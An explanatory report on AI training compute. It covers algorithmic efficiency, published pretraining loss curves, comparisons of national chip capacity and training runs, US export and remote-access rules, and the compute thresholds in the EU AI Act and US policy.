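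Two changes did depend on scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, to the Transformer. The other was the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' balance of model size and training data to Hoffmann and colleagues'. By the paper's extrapolation, these two changes account for 88% of the logarithm of the efficiency gains at 2023 compute levels. If the total gain were 10,000-fold, for example, they would contribute a factor of about 3,300 and everything else a factor of about 3.

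*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of the same effect. A mixture-of-experts design might be only 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A lab with little compute would see little reason to adopt it. In the example of Labs A and B, a threefold advantage at 5 × 10^25 FLOP might therefore shrink to almost nothing in a small test.

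Whether recent progress follows this pattern is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* largely accepts it, and suggests that the poor balance between model size and training data went uncorrected until 2022 partly because it did little harm until training runs became huge. The comment about Gopher, which was a reply to this post, lists many later innovations and puts the gain from one of them, a parameter-updating method called Muon, at about twofold on its own.

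The two sides partly measure different things. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests changes to the training algorithm, while the Gopher example probably reflects better data. Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain from recipes fits the finding of modest gains at small scale, and their 12-fold gain from data suggests that a study of algorithms alone misses a large source of gains.

The rate also depends on the starting point. Today's methods look far more efficient when measured against an LSTM than against a Transformer from 2023, and the gap widens as compute grows. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months, which would keep this distortion small inside a company. The distortion can be larger in outside estimates that cover a decade.

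### OpenAI's loss curve

Because efficiency is so hard to measure, it may be better to compare developers by what their pretraining achieved than by how many operations it took. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing them by pretraining loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards training better text predictors as the main source of progress in AI.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each token that comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses on OpenAI's test data of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the right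 token. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same held-out part of its own code. METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

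The break may reflect OpenAI's history more than the pace of research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), an online commenter argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, in similar terms. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because its curve had been less flat before. That pattern fits gw's explanation, though it doesn't rule out a real acceleration at both companies.

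Techkoll reports no matching break in capability scores, either in Epoch AI's index or in METR's own. In a lightly reviewed note published in December, METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use long answers. If so, a lab could raise its benchmark scores for years while its loss hardly moved, and later lower its loss without a comparable jump in scores.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises some problems with the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the tool that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder predictions to make, which raises the average loss even if the model is just as good. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of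 the curve could be an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

The chart doesn't show training compute either, and Raschka would like to see the same plot with FLOP on the horizontal axis. The old scaling law can't supply the missing compute figures. If Kaplan and colleagues' exponent applied to OpenAI's code, the fall from 0.91 to 0.761 would correspond to about 36 times as much effective compute. But Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a factor of 45 in raw compute, before counting any gain in efficiency. The exponent probably doesn't apply here because it comes from other text and smaller models.

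### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Kaplan answered Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve. The two companies use different test data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. For capability, Kaplan used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

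| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the capability index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Noise in the index can't easily explain a 12-point gap, since Epoch AI's public version gives o3 a score of 147 with an interval of about 145 to 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

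Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. An unreleased model from August 2026 has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

Loss still ranks models well when the differences between them are larger. GPT-6.2 Astra has by far the lowest loss in the table and the highest score. Kaplan concludes that a low loss sets a minimum for what a model can do but no maximum, because reinforcement learning can add a lot after pretraining. Any measure confined to pretraining, including a 6ND estimate from pretraining tokens, also misses what reinforcement learning adds.

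The figures are much less informative about total training compute, which includes reinforcement learning. The near-equal losses suggest that o3 and GPT-4o started from the same or very similar pretrained models. Epoch AI estimated 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o. If o3 started from 5 × 10^25, its reinforcement learning would have needed another 1.6 × 10^26 to match Epoch AI's higher estimate for GPT-4.5, but only 1.4 × 10^25 to match the lower one. So o3 may have beaten a model with a larger total, or it may have used more compute in total because of reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. Its score also benefits from compute used to answer questions, which neither measure includes.

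Kaplan has two further objections to limits based on loss. First, a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how training ends, because customers don't pay for low loss itself. It is harder to make a model look worse on a capability index without selling a worse product. Second, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to combine small pretrained models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

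Despite these objections, Kaplan argues that total training compute reflects capability much less well than loss does, because improvements in algorithms have dominated recent progress. Researchers could test this directly on the models in his charts if Anthropic published their total training compute. McCandlish has disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but that gives only an upper limit. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in one run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

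## Comparing countries by compute

Analysts compare countries by three measures of compute, which are easy to mix up. The first is the training compute of the largest model from a country's developers, which is a count of operations. The other two are capacities, measured as the combined speed of either the AI chips in the country or the AI chips its companies can use, including any they rent abroad.

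| Quantity | Unit | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | FLOP | How much compute a developer chose to put into one model |
| Capacity on a country's soil | FLOP/s | How much work the facilities there could do, for any owner or customer |
| Capacity its companies can reach | FLOP/s | What its developers could train and run, as long as foreign suppliers and governments allow it |

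A country can rank high on one measure of compute and low on another. For example, a country with many data centres may rent most of them to foreigners and have no large model of its own.

A country's computing capacity is a rate, so comparing it with a training run requires multiplying it by time. China's official total in September 2026 was 2,592 EFLOPS, or 2,592 × 10^18 FLOP/s. One day at that speed would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 2.6 million petaflop/s-days, which is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4.5. But no country can use all its chips to train one model, and many of them are already running services for users.

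### The largest training runs

Epoch AI's database, which Our World in Data also uses, records the country of each model's developer. The table compares two of Epoch's estimates for US models with totals calculated from information published by Chinese and French developers. None of the totals comes directly from a developer.

| Model | Developer's country | Training compute, in FLOP | Kind of figure |
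|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | United States | 9.4 × 10^26 | Outside estimate |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | United States | 2.1 × 10^26 | Outside estimate |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | France | 0.6 to 1.2 × 10^25 | Reported chips, assumed time and utilisation |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | China | 4.8 × 10^24 | 6ND from reported inputs |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | China | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6ND from reported inputs |
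| Kimi K2 (2025) | China | 3.0 × 10^24 | 6ND from reported inputs |

Alibaba reported 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3-235B, and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, reported 32 billion and 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2. Mistral said it had trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100, but didn't say for how long. The table's range for Large 3 is based on 60 to 120 days of training at 40% of the BF16 peak. That would be enough to train a model with 41 billion active parameters, as Large 3 has, on 25 to 50 trillion tokens, so the range is at least plausible.

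The table probably understates China's largest runs. ByteDance's Doubao-pro, an older model, is on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, and Chinese companies keep some of their largest models closed. The only 2026 model in the table is American, so part of its lead comes from a year's growth in training compute.

GPT-4.5 took about 44 times as much compute as China's Qwen3-235B. If the largest runs grow fivefold each year, a country with that compute gap would be more than two years behind. The measured gap in capability is much smaller. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier on its Capabilities Index by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the lasting American advantage was in compute, not in the models themselves.

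The seven-month gap and the gap in training compute are easier to reconcile than they look. If efficiency grows about sixfold a year while compute grows about fivefold, effective compute grows about 30-fold a year, or about sevenfold in seven months. GPT-4.5 is the wrong model to compare with, because it was unusually large and far from the best. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is under 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is at most 13 times the figure for Qwen3-235B.

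That leaves a factor of up to two between the compute gap and the capability gap. More efficient Chinese methods, training on the outputs of American models, or errors in the estimates could explain it. The growth rates are too rough to determine which, but they do show that a 44-fold gap in compute between two countries' training runs is not evidence of a 44-fold gap in anything else.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

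Installed computing capacity is harder to estimate than the compute used in a training run, because owners rarely publish it. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

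Satellite images don't show chips, so Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the type, size and number of cooling units show how much heat a building can get rid of. The site has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because it had far too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. Four finished buildings in the other two zones could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment.

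Next they looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because they were moving while the satellite took the picture. Three of the buildings appeared to be running. A local government notice suggested that builders had finished the fourth in September, and *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's database entry for the site, gives late December as the expected opening date.

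Not all of Huawei's racks are full. For a planned building, Epoch AI multiplies the capacity by the area's reported occupancy rate of about 76%, and it says it did the same for the other three. Applying that rate to the four buildings' combined capacity of 286 megawatts gives about 217, close to the 216 Epoch AI lists. The three buildings in operation use 170 megawatts.

To convert the site's power into a number of chips, Cottier and Bye used their colleagues' estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents, meaning its peak speed is 76% of an H100's. Their estimate for the whole site is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

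Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger, or roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If that figure is right, the interval for Horinger is 3 to 12% of Colossus 2's compute. Epoch AI has also given a figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the largest known data centre, which would put Horinger at about 5% of that centre's compute.

It is less clear how the two countries compare overall. Horinger isn't China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, at 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 11% of Colossus 2. A country could also have a lot of capacity spread across many medium-sized sites. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each in mid-2026, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

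The size of the largest site matters mainly for the largest training run, because it is difficult to spread one run over distant sites. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 30% of their BF16 peak. That equals Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 and is 44 times the figure for Qwen3-235B. The published Chinese runs therefore used far less compute than one Chinese site could provide in theory.

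The difference makes sense because Horinger probably serves many customers, and Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre even if no network connects them. Chinese chips are also harder to train on. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least a few more years.

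Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If each accelerator matched a 910C, the cluster could perform about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. This is an upper range for the hardware. The run itself may have used less compute, because a trillion-parameter model could have only 30 billion active parameters and train for a few weeks.

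### Where China's chips come from

Huawei designed the Ascend chips at Horinger, but they may not have been made in China. According to RAND, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced about three million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, for Huawei through a Chinese front company. RAND estimates that together they have the computing power of about a million H100s. That is more than all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026, about 690,000 H100-equivalents by Cottier and Bye's figures. A count of "domestic" chips is therefore a poor measure of what a country's own factories can produce.

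Future supply depends on those factories and on high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that AI chips need in large amounts. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei can use, and will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output of compute. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. It estimates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

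Both projections cover one year of chip sales by one company on each side, so neither is a ratio between countries. Nvidia sells all over the world, and other Chinese companies also make AI chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 70% of the world's installed AI compute and China about 15%. The remaining 15% or so was in all other countries, including those in Europe and the Gulf.

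### China's official total

China's industry ministry publishes a national figure for "intelligent computing", meaning computing capacity for AI. The latest figure is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year (周 and 赵, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026). The ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

The September announcement gives no number format, but the June 2026 total of 2,185 EFLOPS is probably in FP16, a 16-bit format. The ministry said this total was 177% higher than a year earlier. Tao lists the June 2025 total as 788 EFLOPS in FP16, and raising that by 177% gives 2,183, so the two totals almost certainly belong to the same series.

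If China's total is a 16-bit figure, it equals about 2.6 million H100s at their dense 16-bit peak, but it would equal 1.3 million if it were an 8-bit figure.

Comparing China's total of 2,592 EFLOPS with an American figure shows how much the number format matters. Epoch AI also gives Horinger's capacity as 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second, or 160 EFLOPS, but for 8-bit numbers. Colossus 2 has 14 times as much, about 2,240 EFLOPS, so a reader comparing the two totals would conclude that one site in Tennessee nearly matched all of China. In a 16-bit format, Colossus 2 has about 1,120 EFLOPS, or 43% of the Chinese total. If SpaceX advertised its chips' 8-bit speed with sparsity, the same site would appear to have 4,480 EFLOPS, well over China's total.

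The United States has no official total in the same format as China's, so comparing the two requires outside estimates for the US. Even within China, official figures come in different formats. According to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025), the government's programme to move computing to the country's west aimed for a national capacity of 300 EFLOPS in 2025, measured in FP32. That would be about 1,700 EFLOPS in FP16, at the average ratio between the two formats in Epoch AI's 2021 sample of chips. The target may therefore have been much larger than the 788 EFLOPS that China reported in June 2025, even though the number is lower. The target also covered more than AI chips.

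The quoted speed of JUPITER, Europe's best-known supercomputer, also depends on how it is measured. The machine, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each with the arithmetic speed of an H100. Its operators call it an exascale machine because it performs 10^18 operations per second on 64-bit numbers. Nvidia has advertised it at more than 90 exaflop/s for AI, which is consistent with the chips' 8-bit speed with sparsity. Its dense BF16 speed, the figure comparable with China's total, is about 24 exaflop/s. JUPITER has about 30% of Horinger's capacity, and scientists from many fields share the machine.

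Peak speeds also don't measure how much the chips are used. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reported that the ministry put the "utilization rate" of computing facilities nationwide at 71.4% in June 2026, but it did not define the term. The figure can hardly be model FLOP utilisation, since 71.4% would be far above what the best training runs achieve on well-tuned clusters. It is more likely the share of capacity that is rented out or switched on. Multiplying it by 2,185 EFLOPS would not give the operations that China's chips perform.

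The growth of the official total is also hard to match to known chip supplies. The total rose by about 1,400 EFLOPS in the year to June 2026, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. All the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March would account for only half of that. Other Chinese chips and Nvidia chips presumably explain much of the rest. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, this would be about 700,000 H100-equivalents, and probably more, because Nvidia's chips provide more compute per watt.

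Some of the growth may also come from better counting. China Daily reports that the ministry now coordinates the monitoring of computing power nationwide, and a wider survey would include existing capacity that earlier counts missed.

### Total processing performance

US export controls need a measure that doesn't change when a chipmaker quotes a different number format. They use total processing performance, or TPP:

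TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

A multiply-add counts as two operations, and the peak excludes any speedup from sparsity. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. The export control on AI chips that uses this measure took roughly its present form in October 2023, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) simplified it in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in the Federal Register.

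For an H100, multiplying peak teraflop/s by the bit length of the numbers gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 for BF16 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 for FP8. The results are almost the same because halving the bit length doubles the speed. For an Ascend 910C, at 0.76 of an H100, the result is about 12,000.

| Chip | 16-bit peak, in trillions of operations per second | TPP | Chips needed for a combined TPP of 12 million |
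|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 333 |

The last column relates to a limit in the remote-access rule of November 2026. A group of chips has a combined TPP equal to the sum of each chip's TPP, according to the regulation text on CustomsMobile.

TPP would also solve the format problem in national totals. China's 2,592 EFLOPS in FP16 is about 41 billion TPP, and Colossus 2 has about 18 billion, which is again 43% of China's total. H100-equivalents largely solve the problem too, by using one format for every chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows Epoch AI in dividing each chip's peak 8-bit performance by the H100's.

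Neither unit measures how well chips work together. The H800 that DeepSeek used has about the same TPP as an H100, but its links to neighbouring chips are less than half as fast. Neither unit includes memory, which limits how quickly a chip can generate text. Two countries with equal TPP could therefore differ a lot in how much training and inference they can do.

Total processing performance (TPP) also weights operations by their bit length, which training compute doesn't. A cluster that switches from 16-bit (BF16) to 8-bit (FP8) operations can therefore deliver twice the training compute with the same TPP.

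### Assigning a run to a country

The country of a training run is clear only if the developer, its chips and its starting model all come from the same place. Three cases show how the figures can point to different countries:

| Case | Country of the run in Epoch AI's database | Country with the capacity on its soil | Country whose company uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lab rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia | China | Malaysia | China |
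| A US lab trains in the United Arab Emirates | United States | United Arab Emirates | United States |
| A Canadian company trains a Chinese base model further on US soil | Canada | United States | Canada |

Malaysia is a concern for US officials. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on worldwide access to AI chips. Quartz (2026) reported that it was then unclear whether Chinese companies had been able to buy advanced Nvidia chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that the licence requirement depended on where the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered, and that this requirement predated the abandoned rule.

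In the Gulf states, the owner and the user of a data centre often come from different countries. The Emirati company G42 agreed in 2025 to build a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Counting that site as Emirati capacity would accurately describe where the chips are but greatly overstate what Emirati developers can train. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses satellite images to follow the development of a data centre in Ajman, another emirate, but such images can't show whose models run there.

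Reused base models raise a different problem, because the earlier training may have taken place in another country. Thomson Reuters, based in Toronto, built Thomson by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. The company's own training took about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, after correcting one stage. If Alibaba trained the base model, which has 17 billion active parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen3, that training would have taken 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 94% of the combined total.

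Epoch AI's main total includes the base model's training compute, so a chart by developer's country would show nearly 4 × 10^24 FLOP for Canada, almost all of it used by a Chinese company. A chart of only the new compute would avoid this, but it would make the Canadian model look as if it had needed very little compute. New compute is the better figure for a claim about what a country's developers can do without foreign help.

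### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company could rent chips in a third country's data centres even if those chips needed a licence to enter China. This was possible because BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't subject to its export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

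Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much capacity Chinese companies have gained by renting chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that researchers know fairly well how many chips China makes and buys, but that providers don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers. In October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* relayed a *South China Morning Post* estimate of one million H100-equivalents for the year, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the first figure is right, renting added almost 40% to the 2.6 million H100-equivalents in China. The 2027 figure would give Chinese companies more capacity abroad than the country had at home in 2026.

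Two changes in November made that forecast doubtful. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had set its cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that black-market prices for racks of its B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. Then, on 19 November, a new US rule on remote access took effect. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

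The rule still controls chips, not computing time. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to certain customers. These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Compute is significant above a combined TPP of 12 million, whether in a single data centre or across several that share work over a network as one system. The rule also applies if a data centre changes customers after the chips have arrived.

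A limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s, which is small by current training standards. At 40% of their BF16 peak, these chips would perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, about 2.7 times the limit. With 758 chips, the same pretraining would have taken 146 days instead of 54. A run the size of GPT-4.5's would take 22 years.

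The limit is on speed, so a customer could still train a fairly large model below it by taking longer. The two law firms' summaries don't make clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of a site's customers together. Morrison Foerster writes of compute provided to "companies" in the listed countries, and Wiley of compute provided to "an entity". If a data centre has to add up the compute it provides to all its Chinese customers, 758 H100s is the limit for the whole site, but if each customer counts separately, the site could serve many of them. Morrison Foerster says the industry should consider commenting on the threshold and on how compute is added up, which it calls key issues. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

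The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. It restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, AIAIAI.FYI reports. SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business. It expects Chinese labs may train their models in China and use foreign data centres mainly to run them. The compute Chinese companies can use could therefore fall by hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents within a few months, while the ministry's total for chips in China keeps rising.

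## Compute thresholds in law

Unlike the US chip rule of November 2026, laws on AI models mostly set thresholds in total operations, so the length of the training run doesn't matter. These thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents, but none of them bans a model. As of December 2026, the two clearest examples in force are the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's of 10^26 FLOP.

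### Above 10^25 FLOP in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model meets this test if its cumulative training compute, counted under the Commission's accounting rules, exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

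Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires the provider of such a model to test it, including with deliberate attacks, and to reduce any systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from intruders.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will (European Commission's *Article 52*). Providers usually learn this before the model meets the threshold. Companies reserve their chips well before a large run, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines tell them to estimate the total compute before pretraining starts. An estimate above 10^25 FLOP starts the two-week period.

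A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute even after release, because the Commission treats everything the provider later does to the model as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold if its provider added 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning a year later.

In the notification, the provider must state the compute to two significant figures, even though the estimate may be off by 30%, and explain how it arrived at that figure.

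### Contesting the classification

When a provider notifies the Commission about a model, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has the burden of proof. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission expects benchmark results to support this, or forecasts if training hasn't finished. It also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold.

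The Commission compares the model with the best models at the time of notification, so the standard rises as models improve. A provider with a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should have an easier case in 2026 than it would have had in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Safety measures don't help the provider's case, because the Commission considers that a model with strong safeguards still poses the risk and needs continuing protection.

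The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission designated a model under its own criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

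### The 10^23 line for general-purpose models

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can do, without a compute threshold. The Commission's guidelines add an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP, based on typical models with about a billion parameters. A model trained with more compute than this probably qualifies if it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text.

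The guidelines allow for exceptions to the test in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP produces text and exceeds the threshold, but it isn't a general-purpose model because it does only one job. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do many different tasks. The threshold is low for ordinary language models. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, exceeds it, having taken about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

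Providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements, unless the model has systemic risk.

### The one-third rule

The Commission treats a company that further trains someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), WilmerHale considers this especially relevant to companies that adapt models for health, finance or marketing.

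If the company trains all the parameters, the 6ND rule puts the same number of parameters on both sides of the comparison, and they cancel. The test then depends only on the amount of data:

tokens in the modification > tokens in the original training / 3

For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold is 5.2 trillion tokens. A company that freezes the model and trains a small add-on needs only about four operations per parameter for each token, so it would reach the threshold at 7.8 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large and says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

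If a company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the line at a third of the relevant threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other.

This substitution can reverse the result. Thomson Reuters' own training of Thomson took about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, after correcting one stage. If Alibaba used 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model, the threshold is a third of that, 1.2 × 10^24, and Thomson is well below it. Without an estimate for the base model, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^22, and Thomson would be about seven times above it. A company in this position has good reason to estimate the base model's compute and record the estimate.

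A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks, have a model recalled from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

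The EU amended the AI Act just before enforcement began but did not change the compute threshold. The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) go from Article 50 to Article 56, leaving Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. The Commission can still change the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that either Parliament or the Council can block. The main change for developers of large models is wider supervision. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission's AI Office now also oversees certain products that they build on their own models.

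### Two abandoned federal rules in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations into US policy in October 2023. Developers had to tell the federal government about models trained with more compute than that and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

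The order also set a threshold for computing clusters of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would need about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

A week earlier, the Commerce Department had issued the AI Diffusion Framework. Besides restricting chip exports, it would have required a licence to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced the framework's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Neither rule is in force today, but state law still uses the 10^26 threshold.

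### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

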